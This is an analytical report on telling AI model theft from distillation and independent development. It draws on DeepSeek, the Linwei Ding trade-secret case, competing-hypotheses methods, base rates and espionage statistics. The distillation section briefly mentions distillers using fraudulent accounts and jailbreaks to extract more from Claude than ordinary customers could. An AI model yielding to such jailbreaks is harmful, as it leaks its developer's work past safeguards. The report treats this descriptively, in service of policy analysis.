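# How to judge whether a rival's AI was stolen or developed independently

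## What counts as stolen AI, and the methods analysts use to judge it

When a foreign rival catches up in artificial intelligence (AI) faster than the leading countries and companies expected, it may have stolen their work, done the work itself, or mixed the two. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the best American models of the time at mathematics and programming. People in Washington and Silicon Valley immediately disagreed about how DeepSeek had done it. Intelligence analysts, in government or in private firms, are usually the ones who decide between the explanations. They rarely have a confession or a copied file, so they have to judge from incomplete evidence. Intelligence agencies, especially the CIA, have spent about half a century developing methods for this.

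This judgment matters because better security at the leading laboratories will slow down a rival that depends on theft, but will change little if the rival can do the work itself. In the second case, a government that counted on security to slow the rival will have misjudged how much time it has.

### What a rival could take, and what it can lawfully learn

The most valuable thing to steal is a finished model. It consists mostly of model weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model gives good answers. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money. Running it takes far less, and anyone who has the weights can do it. A thief who copied the weights would have the victim's model almost immediately, though not necessarily the knowledge to build the next one.

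To train its own models, a rival would want the code and the training methods, such as the software that keeps thousands of chips working together, the recipe for mixing the training data, and the notes on which experiments failed. These are less useful than a finished model's weights at first, since the rival still has to do the training on its own chips, but probably more useful over the following years. They are also much easier to take, because a good idea about training may fit on one page or in somebody's memory, while the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes.

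Chip designs are further removed from AI models. Files that describe a processor's circuits could help a country's whole AI industry, but only if the country has factories that can make the chip, and the benefit might take years to show up in any model.

A rival can also collect a model's answers without accessing its files. Training another model on those answers is called distillation. It can be done with or without permission, and people disagree about whether it counts as theft.

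A rival can legally get much of what it needs. Researchers publish their methods, and several companies let anyone download their models' weights, so a rival can run a strong model, study it and train it further. A rival can also hire a competitor's engineers, who may use their skill and general experience in the new job but may not bring their old employer's documents or trade secrets. Courts have trouble applying that distinction, and outsiders can hardly see it at all, because in both cases they see a company hire someone from a competitor and then get better at what the competitor does.

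Independent development means a rival's own work, including work that builds on openly published research, since hardly any AI laboratory works in isolation. Two groups that read the same papers and face the same problems will sometimes reach the same result without either copying the other. This is called convergence, and it is why a close resemblance between two models doesn't prove much by itself.

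### Why people disagree about distillation

Distillation began as a way to make small models by training a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", often by matching the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible answer. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes how the term's meaning has since widened. A developer can now distill someone else's model without seeing its weights or code, by training a weaker model on its answers to prompts or by having it grade the weaker model's work.

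AI companies routinely distill one another's models. Elon Musk acknowledged, while testifying in his case against OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

The complaint against some Chinese laboratories concerns how much model output they collected and how they obtained it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in February 2026 that three of these laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, the White House warned in a memorandum of industrial-scale campaigns, and a House committee advanced a bill with "Model Theft" in its title.

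Sokhansanj argues on legal grounds that theft is the wrong word for distillation. Copyright covers a model's code, which the distiller doesn't copy, and it generally doesn't cover text that a machine wrote without enough human authorship. Distillation does not in itself copy a patented method. Trade secret law requires an owner to make reasonable efforts at secrecy, and a company that supplies answers to anyone with an account is hardly keeping those answers secret. He thinks the trade secret argument is stronger where a distiller runs coordinated accounts and uses jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) to learn more than an ordinary customer could, but he still doesn't expect it to win under current law. Distillation does often break the developer's terms of service. A distiller that uses false identities to regain access after the developer cuts it off may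 also break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

This account of American law is persuasive, but it mostly doesn't answer the analyst's question. An analyst judging how well a rival would do on its own cares mainly whether the rival needed the stronger model's answers, and only secondarily whether it broke a contract to get them. Public evidence of that need is thin. Sokhansanj points out that Anthropic attributed only 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, compared with 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, two other Chinese developers, yet DeepSeek's model is among China's most powerful. Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models, so the figures can't show how much DeepSeek distilled in total, but they do make it harder to argue that the developer that distils most ends up with the best model.

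Analysts do best to reserve the word "theft" for taking weights, code, unpublished methods or designs without permission. They can then call distillation "distillation" and state whether the developer allowed it and how the distiller got access.

### What technical examination could establish about DeepSeek

In April 2025 the National Security Data and Policy Institute (NSDPI) at the University of Virginia published *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek*, a short assessment of the DeepSeek case. It covers theft, distillation and the suspicion that DeepSeek had got around American export controls on advanced chips, though very little in it could be based on technical proof.

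The institute had no way to determine whether DeepSeek had stolen any model weights. It judged theft unlikely because there were no secondary indicators, the signs one would expect around a theft even if the thief were not caught. It also noted that weight files are massive and that probably only the victim would notice the theft. The first point supports the institute's judgment, because a massive file is hard to move without leaving a trace. The second weakens it, because if only the victim can see the trace, an outsider has to trust that the victim would have noticed the theft and reported it. The institute's judgment seems fair, but it depends on an assumption about how American laboratories monitor their systems and what they disclose.

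By contrast, the institute thought distillation was likely, because the methods are widely available and a developer who doesn't use them has to pay human annotators to show a model which answers people prefer. It proposed a test in which researchers would distil several known models into new ones, identify the linguistic habits that carry over, and use them to build a measure of similarity. Even so, it thought certainty was most likely impossible, because language models are probabilistic and can answer the same question differently each time.

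NSDPI identified no straightforward test for whether a stage of development, such as a training method or part of a data pipeline, was stolen. It noted that many proprietary systems build on public academic research. Two developers may therefore share a method because one stole it or because both drew on the same published work.

The question about chips raises the same difficulty. DeepSeek said that it had used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls. The institute could not confirm this independently. It calculated that DeepSeek's training methods would make the reported efficiency possible on that hardware, so the company's account could be true, but the calculation does not prove that it is. To test the account further, investigators would have to buy the same chips, reproduce DeepSeek's low-level code and see whether training sped up by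 the claimed factor of about 45. NSDPI considered this slow and expensive, and suggested looking at power consumption, materials and staffing instead.

This forensic work can rule out some explanations, and better tools would rule out more. An analyst still has to decide how much weight to give a missing trace, how far to trust a company's account of itself, and what to make of a motive. Two careful analysts can judge these differently and both sound convincing. Intelligence officers faced this problem long before anyone worried about AI.

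### Where the analysts' methods came from

Richards Heuer joined the CIA in 1951 and worked for 24 years in operations, the side of the agency that recruits and runs spies. He became interested in analytical methods through a dispute over Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the Soviet KGB who defected to the United States in the 1960s. CIA officers argued for about a decade over whether Nosenko was genuine or had been sent by the KGB to deceive them. According to the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, a memorial to him, Heuer read the enormous case against Nosenko and found it persuasive, then read the case for him and found it more persuasive still. He came to think that both sides had written the equivalent of lawyers' briefs, each picking out the evidence that suited its conclusion. The arguments about DeepSeek are similar.

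Heuer moved to the CIA's analytic directorate in 1975 and began to study how the mind handles incomplete evidence. His answer to the Nosenko problem was analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which an analyst tests all the explanations side by side. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. According to the memorial, the method had an early success. A graduate of a CIA course on deception, which Heuer had helped design and teach, used ACH to show that Libya had fooled American analysts into believing that an accidental fire had destroyed its chemical weapons plant. This is a colleague's recollection of one case, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works.

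*Jack Davis (1930–2016)* (Vaart, 2016) recounts that Davis, after a career as a CIA analyst, created a course on intelligence successes and failures and taught it from 1983. He promoted what he called "alternative analysis", which meant weighing rival explanations and looking at events from the other country's point of view. Accounts differ on whether Davis or Heuer was the founder. Heuer traced the idea to Davis in a later handbook with Randolph Pherson, as extracts in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) show. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) traces it to Heuer.

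A structured analytic technique is a set procedure in which an analyst writes down hypotheses, evidence and assumptions so that others can check them. Heuer and Pherson date the present name to 2005. The timing reflected recent failures by American agencies, which had not stopped the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had then wrongly told their government that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which has a section on alternative analysis.

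In *From Mandate to Results*, Fingar (2024) recalls carrying out the analytic reforms as the first deputy director of national intelligence for analysis. His office set common standards and trained new analysts from every agency together, despite stubborn resistance from one of the largest agencies. He says most of the required practices were old ones repackaged. Structured techniques spread through the agencies in these years, but *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by RAND researchers Artner, Girven and Bruce, found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved analysis.

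### The basic terms

A doctor with a feverish patient can illustrate the four ideas that matter most.

Diagnosticity is how well a piece of evidence separates one hypothesis from another. Heuer illustrates it with a fever in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can learn very little about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause fever. Similarly, if a rival's model performs as well as an American one, that is weak evidence of how it was developed, because one would expect the same result after theft, distillation or honest work.

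Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) compares each piece of evidence with each hypothesis in a matrix and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. A doctor using it would write the possible illnesses across the top of a page and the symptoms and test results down the side, then look for results that rule an illness out. Richards Heuer, who developed the technique, focused on the evidence against each hypothesis because many facts will fit almost any reasonable one. He also warned against dropping a hypothesis merely because nobody has found evidence for it, particularly where an opponent would have hidden the evidence. By that standard, the hypothesis that DeepSeek stole model weights is unproven, and an analyst should keep it on the list with a low probability.

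The base rate is how often something happens in a class of comparable cases. In a London winter, a fever is far more often influenza than malaria, so a sensible doctor starts by thinking influenza more likely, even if the patient's shivering fits both. The National Research Council objected that the matrix in the usual form of ACH gives no weight to how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with. The analyst therefore has to supply a prior, which is the probability they give a hypothesis before weighing the evidence of the case.

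Mirror-imaging is assuming that a rival thinks, works and chooses as the analyst's own side would. A doctor makes the same mistake if she always finishes her own course of tablets and so never asks whether her patient stopped taking his.

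## Splitting the question and listing the explanations

Analysts get further if they split "Did the rival steal it?" into four questions that need different evidence: did anyone take something, did it reach the developer, did the developer use it, and how much time or money did it save compared with what would have happened anyway? Copied files may never reach a developer, or the developer may find them useless, or use them and save only a week. Analysts should ask separately whether a state directed the theft, since a lone thief can help a rival a great deal and a spy service can steal things that nobody ever uses.

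The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is useful practice because it went to a full criminal trial, which left far more public evidence than most suspected AI thefts do. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage is stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or something it controls. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, this was the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August.

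### What Ding took

Ding took designs for the machines that train AI models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists seven categories of trade secret, which cover Google's own AI chips, its systems for linking thousands of chips into a supercomputer, the software that distributes work among the chips, and a custom network card. None covers model weights or the recipe for training a model. A Chinese company with everything Ding copied would still have had to make or buy the chips, build the data centre and train a model.

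The government counted 1,255 copied documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of them as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The smaller figure is the better guide to what a rival might have gained, although Ding's lawyers disputed even that. They argued that Google had hardly kept many of the documents secret, because more than 160,000 of its employees and contractors could open them.

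Google's software monitored and logged transfers out of its network, but Ding got around it by pasting text into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those to a personal account. He did this from May 2022 until the following spring. In early December 2023 Google caught him uploading a later batch, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google discovered the original uploads only at the end of that month, about 19 months after they began. It went looking for them because it had learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup.

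The University of Virginia institute doubted that DeepSeek had stolen any weights, but it was assuming that the victim would have noticed a theft. Google monitors its network better than most companies, yet it didn't notice Ding's theft of documents for a year and a half. But Ding pasted the documents into a notes application, which can't be done with hundreds of gigabytes of weights. His case should therefore lower an analyst's confidence that a company would notice stolen documents much more than confidence that it would notice stolen weights.

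### Whether it reached a developer, and whether anyone used it

In this case the thief and the developer were nearly the same person, whereas an analyst usually has to trace stolen material from one to the other. In June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and by May 2023 he had founded and was running another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Zhisuan proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips, which was close to Ding's work at Google. He sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that included the company's plan for Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

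So Zhisuan had the files in the sense that its founder could open them. It is much less clear whether anyone used them to build anything. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them. A defence lawyer has a motive to say this, but when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the verdict, it too mentioned no finished product, only copying, plans and pitches to investors. The FBI seized Ding's devices on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing. He may have made another copy before then, but the seizure left him little time to use the files.

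The jury's verdict doesn't help here, because the theft charges concerned taking secrets with the intention of benefiting someone other than Google, and prosecutors didn't have to show that anyone had benefited. The American government's later sanctions don't help much either. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the startup programme that had funded it and three related entities. It stated that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A company can meet the first half of that test through its founder's conduct without benefiting from the theft.

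The public record therefore contains evidence of a theft and of a company that hoped to profit from it, but no evidence that the theft affected any Chinese AI system. Investigators may know more than they have disclosed. But anyone who cites the Ding case to argue that theft explains China's progress in AI is treating evidence that something was taken as evidence that it made a difference.

### How much time a theft saves

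Prosecutors argued that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" and undercut a decade of Google's work. That decade is how long Google took to do the work first, so it doesn't measure how much time a rival saved. The rival's saving is the gap between the date it reached a capability and the date it would have done so without the stolen material. Nobody observes the second date, so an analyst has to estimate it from what else the rival had, such as published papers, chips and software it could buy, and engineers it could hire.

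Suppose a company would need 24 months to write its own software for a large cluster. With stolen designs, it needs three months to understand them and 15 to adapt them, so it saves six months. But if it also has to wait 24 months for its chips, the theft saves it no time, because its own software would have been ready when the chips arrived. The theft may still save it a good deal in salaries. An analyst should therefore estimate the savings in time and money separately, and find out what was holding the rival up before concluding that a theft sped it up.

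Publication also limits how much time a theft can save. If another laboratory publishes an equivalent method nine months after the theft, the theft saved the rival about nine months at most on that method, because the rival could have started from the paper instead. Useful AI ideas often leak or reappear within a year, so this limit can be quite short. But stolen notes about failed experiments can save a rival from dead ends that no published paper mentions, and an outsider will probably underestimate that benefit. Historians still disagree, decades later, about how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb program.

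Analysts can estimate the probability of each step and multiply them. Suppose they think it 90% likely that someone took a laboratory's methods, 50% likely that the methods then reached a particular developer, and 40% likely that the developer used them if they did. The chance that all three happened is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%. If using the methods would have saved six months, the expected saving is about one month. A headline about "likely theft" would be accurate but very misleading about the effect. For Ding's documents, the first probability is close to 100%, and nearly all the uncertainty is about whether they reached the developer and whether it used them.

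### Whether a state directed it

The espionage verdict did not prove that Beijing was behind the theft. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. A thief who acts alone can be guilty of economic espionage if he means to benefit a foreign state.

Prosecutors could not prove even that. Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026 but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. By late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", in the judge's words, quoted in MLex's *Former Google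 engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

Much of the argument was about dates. The thefts that prosecutors put to the jury ended in April 2023. The evidence about the Chinese state came from the following autumn and winter, when Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and Zhisuan planned to sell its services to government agencies and universities. Prosecutors replied that a jury could reasonably find that he had held the plan since May 2022. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria, at a hearing on the verdict, called it "a real stretch" to infer from Ding's later intention that he already had it at the time of the thefts. Analysts can easily make the same mistake if they assume that a company with close ties to its government today had them when the suspected theft took place.

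An official could still have been involved despite the acquittal, because a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, while an analyst can usefully report a 10% chance. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, ABC News reported, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says Ding is appealing his theft conviction. Based on what is public, though, the Chinese state looks like a sponsor and customer Ding hoped to win rather than his employer.

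That distinction affects forecasts. A spy service can pick targets at several laboratories and pass what it gets to whichever developer can use it best, whereas Ding had one employer's files and one small startup. An analyst who treats both as "Chinese theft" will expect far too much from the next thief like Ding, or too little from a spy service.

### Writing the list of hypotheses

Once the questions are separate, the analyst can list explanations for the result that needs explaining. For a rival's model that suddenly matches the best American ones, a workable first list is:

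- **Stolen weights.** The developer obtained an American laboratory's weights without permission and built its model from them.
- **Stolen methods.** It obtained unpublished code, designs or training recipes without permission, and would not have reached this level by this date without them.
- **Distillation.** It trained on a stronger model's answers, and would have fallen short without them.
- **Knowledge carried by people.** Engineers who had worked at leading laboratories brought skill and experience that the developer lacked, but no documents or trade secrets.
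- **Own work on published research.** The developer got there with open papers, open models and its own experiments, and nothing above made a material difference.

Each entry should state what the developer got and how it would have done without it. "The developer distilled an American model" is a poor hypothesis, because it could be true of a developer that would have done just as well without distilling. Each entry should also rule something out, so that the analyst knows what finding would count against it. State direction and legality don't belong on the list. "Theft" and "theft directed by Beijing" can both be true, so treating them as competing explanations will give meaningless results.

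The Ding case shows how hard it can be to tell two neighbouring entries apart. Ding told investors about his experience with Google's systems, which he had gained through years of authorised work, but he also had the files. If Zhisuan had built a good cluster, outsiders would have seen the same product whether he had worked from memory or from the PDFs.

### What goes wrong with a vague list

Because ACH counts the evidence against each hypothesis, it unfairly favors vague ones. Suppose investigators learn from a developer's logs that it trained its model from scratch over several months. That is strong evidence against stolen weights, but not against "the developer benefited from American technology". Nothing else they might find would count against that hypothesis either, since nearly every AI developer in the world has benefited from American technology. ACH would therefore rank the vague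 hypothesis first, and the reader of the assessment may well take it to mean theft.

The same trick works for the other side. ABC News reported that China's commerce ministry responded to the sanctions by crediting the country's AI progress to basic research, investment, independent innovation and "open cooperation". Almost any history of a Chinese model could fit that description, including one that involved a lot of distillation. The remedy is to write all the hypotheses at about the same level of detail, because otherwise the most specific one will draw all the objections.

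Leaving a hypothesis off the list does even more damage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival's model repeats some odd phrases typical of an American one. An analyst starts with a 45% probability for distillation, 5% for stolen weights and 50% for the developer's own work. She thinks the phrases would turn up 60% of the time after distillation, 30% of the time with stolen weights, and 5% of the time otherwise, since the phrases also circulate on the web. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives:

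| Hypothesis | All three on the list | Distillation left off |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 87% | – |
| Stolen weights | 5% | 37.5% |
| Own work | 8% | 62.5% |

Both columns use the same evidence. Stolen weights go from a remote possibility to a serious suspicion only because the analyst forgot the explanation that fits best, so its probability was spread over the explanations that remained.

No list of explanations is complete, so it's sensible to reserve a little probability for "something else". The matrix can't score it, because it makes no specific predictions. But if every named hypothesis fits the evidence badly, the analyst should look for a new one before choosing the best of those listed.

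### Handling mixtures

ACH works properly only if the hypotheses exclude each other, so that evidence against one makes the rest more likely. In real cases they rarely do. A developer might read every public paper, hire two engineers from a competitor, distil a rival's model to improve its own, and buy a stolen design. Listing every mixture as a separate hypothesis is unwieldy, because every developer does some work of its own and each of the other four sources on the list can be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations.

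One solution is to ask for the main cause, the source that contributed more than any other. This makes the hypotheses exclusive again, so they fit straight into the matrix, and the answer takes one sentence. It also requires the least information, which helps in the first week of a case. But the answer leaves out other sources that may matter. A minister who hears "mainly distillation" may decide that the laboratories' security is fine, even though stolen code contributed almost as much. And if the developer would have failed without either source, there is no main cause.

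Splitting the case by capability avoids some of this. The analyst asks separately how the rival got its chips and cluster, how it did the main training run, and how it taught the model to reason or follow instructions. A developer might have built its cluster using documents like Ding's and its model using published research. Evidence and countermeasures also tend to apply to one part at a time. Closing fraudulent accounts, for example, does nothing about a stolen chip design. But splitting the case takes more work and leaves less evidence for each part. The analyst also can't judge each part in isolation, because a developer that stole one thing is more likely to have stolen another.

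Estimating shares comes closest to what a decision-maker wants to know, but shares are hard to define. Suppose a developer would have needed 24 months alone, 15 with distillation, 18 with stolen code, and 12 with both. Distillation saved nine months if the analyst counts it first, but only six if she counts the stolen code first. The code likewise saved six months if counted first and three if counted second. Averaging over the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives distillation 7.5 of the 12 months saved and the code 4.5. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but all four development times are estimates, and three of them are for scenarios that never happened.

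In most cases it is probably best to split the question by capability and ask for the main cause of each part. This keeps the matrix usable and avoids forcing a single verdict on a whole model. An estimate of each cause's share is worth adding where the analyst can defend the dates behind it, and is best given as a range in a stated unit, such as "distillation saved between three and nine months".

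## How common theft and independent discovery are, and how to set the starting odds

The starting odds an analyst gives theft and independent development affect the conclusion more than most people expect. Suppose that 5% of the models that match a leading model within months rely mainly on theft, and that a test, perhaps one for suspicious similarities between models, flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 such models, the test would flag 40 of the 50 that rely mainly on theft and 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30%, would be cases of theft.

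People tend to guess something nearer 80%, because they confuse the chance that the alarm flags a stolen model with the chance that a flagged model is stolen. With the same alarm, different priors give very different answers:

| Models that rest mainly on theft | Flagged models that rest mainly on theft |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 89% |

Two analysts who agree completely about the alarm can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and to settle their disagreement they need to argue about the first column. Nobody keeps a register of AI models and their true origins, so analysts have to estimate the figures from the history of science, patent suits, espionage cases and the release dates of AI models.

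### How often people find the same thing independently

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Scheele and Priestley both isolated oxygen, and Bell and Gray both described a telephone in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such cases. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, reported on a study of 264 more that he had made with Elinor Barber. In a 1961 paper, quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he had proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that seem to have had a single discoverer. His proposal is hard to test, but it is worth taking seriously because once somebody publishes a result, everyone else who was close to it has to stop, so many second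 discoveries never happen.

A list of multiple discoveries can't be used to estimate how common independent discovery is, though, because its compilers looked for multiples and didn't count discoveries that only one person made. They also didn't count failures. As Merton pointed out, historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it without solving it.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, avoided the first problem by searching more than 40 million journal articles. They used the Disruption Index, which is high when later researchers cite a new paper and stop citing the older work it built on. They counted a multiple discovery when two papers independently displaced the same older paper in this way, and found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples. Citations can't show whether the second team had heard about the first team's work at a conference,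 so some of these multiples may be less independent than they look.

Li and colleagues also found that some discoveries have far more discoverers than Merton's model predicts, and this finding is more useful for setting a prior. Merton had modelled multiple discoveries with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens if it happens at random around a fixed average. Under this model, if one team on average solves each problem, 42% of the problems that anyone solves will have two or more solvers. If the average is three teams, the figure is 84%. Since some discoveries have many more discoverers than this model predicts, an analyst shouldn't apply one rate of convergence to everything. It's better to ask how many capable teams were working on the problem at the time. For the main problems in AI, the answer is usually several very well-funded teams, all reading the same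 papers.

Merton's 264 cases also suggest that accusations of theft can be unreliable. He and Barber found strenuous fights over priority in 92% of the multiple discoveries before 1700 and 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. These fights often included charges of plagiarism, even though Merton classed the discoveries as independent. A developer who sees a rival produce something very similar to its own work will naturally suspect theft, whether or not any occurred.

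Denials aren't much better as evidence, because people can borrow an idea without knowing it. Merton calls this cryptomnesia. His example is the statistician W. Allen Wallis, who thought he and a co-author had invented a convenient way of numbering the tables in a textbook. A reader told him that a 1932 handbook had used the same system. Wallis replied that he almost certainly had the handbook in his office, didn't remember ever opening it, and might have seen the system there and forgotten. An engineer who moves from one AI laboratory to another could likewise reuse a training method without realizing it, and sincerely deny having taken it.

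### Public-key cryptography, discovered in secret and then in public

In most multiple discoveries, the second discoverer might have picked up a hint from the first. Public-key cryptography is a rare case where the first discovery was an official secret. It lets people who have never met communicate privately without first exchanging a secret key, and much of the security of the internet depends on it.

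James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, which relied on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published essentially Williamson's method in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT came up with essentially Cocks's method in 1977.

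Within four years of Cocks's work, American researchers had reproduced both of GCHQ's main inventions, with nearly the same mathematics. No evidence of a leak has ever emerged, and the Americans left a detailed public record of how they made their discoveries. They also made the two inventions in the opposite order, which would be odd if they had been working from GCHQ's files. Still, a GCHQ security officer who read the American papers in 1977 would have had good reason to suspect a leak.

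One case can't show how often this happens, and we know about this one only because GCHQ declassified it. Agencies may hold other secrets that outsiders have rediscovered, as well as secrets that nobody has come near, and no outsider can count either kind. Still, an analyst who thinks a close match to secret work must mean theft should first have to explain this case.

### How often courts find copying

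Patent suits come closest to the data an analyst wants. They are a large set of disputes in which one company's product appears to do what another's invention does, and some records show whether the defendant copied. In *Copying in Patent Law* (2008), Cotropia and Lemley examined 193 complaints filed in two American federal districts between 2000 and 2007. Only 21 (10.9%) alleged copying. They also examined 1,871 published decisions. Patent owners alleged copying in 129 of these, and courts found it in 33, or 1.76% of all the decisions. For computers and software, courts found copying in less than 1% of decisions.

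These figures are lower than the way people talk about patent infringers would suggest. Part of the explanation is that a patent owner can win without proving copying, because someone who invents the same thing independently still infringes the patent. But owners have good reasons to allege copying if they can. It helps to show infringement, it may increase the damages, and juries prefer a story about theft to one about accidental overlap. Cotropia and Lemley also found that nearly 70% of the complaints didn't allege that the defendant had known about the patent before the suit. Many of these defendants probably developed their products independently.

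Some of the others will have copied without the patent owner finding out, and Cotropia and Lemley caution that an owner's silence doesn't prove independence. Court records may also miss companies that copied deliberately but designed around the patent, because nobody sues them. And a patent is a public document, so copying one is different from breaking into a network to take unpublished code. Only five of the 193 complaints alleged that the defendant had taken trade secrets.

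Plaintiffs alleged copying in 65% of the complaints about pharmaceuticals, but only 3% of those about software. The drug cases mostly involved makers of generic medicines, who have to copy the active ingredient because the law requires their product to work in the same way as the original. An analyst who based the starting odds on drug patents would therefore assume that copying was more likely than not. Software seems the better comparison for AI, although AI developers, like generic drug makers, are trying to match a product that everyone can see.

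### What counts of espionage cases measure

People who think theft explains most of China's progress usually cite espionage cases. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington lists 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States, which the Eastern Europe Studies Centre dates to between 2000 and 2023. Where CSIS could identify the actor and the intent, 54% of the incidents were attempts to get commercial technology and 29% were attempts to get military technology. Chinese military or government employees were directly involved in 49% of those incidents, and private Chinese citizens accounted for 41%.

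The CSIS list works out at about nine cases a year. The FBI's director said in January 2022 that more than 2,000 of the bureau's investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology, and that it was opening a new counterintelligence case about every 12 hours (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). That would be roughly 730 a year, about 80 times the CSIS figure. The gap is so large because CSIS lists incidents that became public, while the FBI counts cases it has opened, some of which will come to nothing.

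Some flaws in both counts make theft look rarer than it is, and others make it look more common. CSIS leaves out espionage against American firms in China, attempts to smuggle controlled goods, and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits that American companies have brought against Chinese entities. It warns that its list probably understates the scale of the problem, because undetected thefts can't be listed. But several of its entries describe only alleged thefts. CSIS also acknowledges that the rise in cases after 2009 may partly reflect more reporting, because the government had become less reluctant to name China. Investigators also find more cases where they look harder. For several years the Justice Department ran a programme specifically to look for Chinese cases, and some of the people it charged turned out to have stolen nothing.

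Even a perfect count of thefts wouldn't be a base rate, because it has no denominator. CSIS reports far more cases involving China than any other country, but that comparison is about who steals American technology, and an analyst needs to know how much of China's technology depends on theft. As an invented example, if Chinese companies bring out 1,000 important new products a year and nine thefts each lead to a different one, fewer than 1% of the products depend on theft. If the true number of thefts is ten times as high, the share is 9%. Either figure could be right even if China commits nearly all the thefts.

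Many thefts also lead to no product. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted Ji Wang, a former scientist at the glass company Corning, of economic espionage. According to the Department of Justice's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*, he had taken hundreds of files from an $11.4 million military research project on optical fibres for high-powered lasers. He was negotiating with Chinese government entities for tens of millions of dollars to start a business, but law enforcement stopped him before he could. His case belongs in any count of thefts, as Linwei Ding's does, but there is no sign that the theft gave China a laser.

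### How much a large espionage programme achieved

East Germany's spy service, the Stasi, kept unusually good records, which make it possible to estimate how much theft benefits the thief. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* describes a database of 189,725 pieces of information that East German sources sent home from abroad between 1970 and 1989, about 26 a day. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared this flow with the total factor productivity of East and West German industries, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

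They found that spying narrowed the gap. Without it, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For instance, if East Germany's productivity was half of West Germany's, it would have been about 43% without spying. ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank that cites this research, adds that a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of stolen information reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

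This is a substantial return for a spy service, but not nearly enough to show that East German industry rested mainly on theft. East Germany ran one of the most thorough industrial espionage programmes on record for two decades and was still far behind at the end. It also had more to gain from stealing than a Chinese AI laboratory does, because Western export controls and its own government cut it off from much that its competitors could buy, while an AI laboratory can download most of what it needs.

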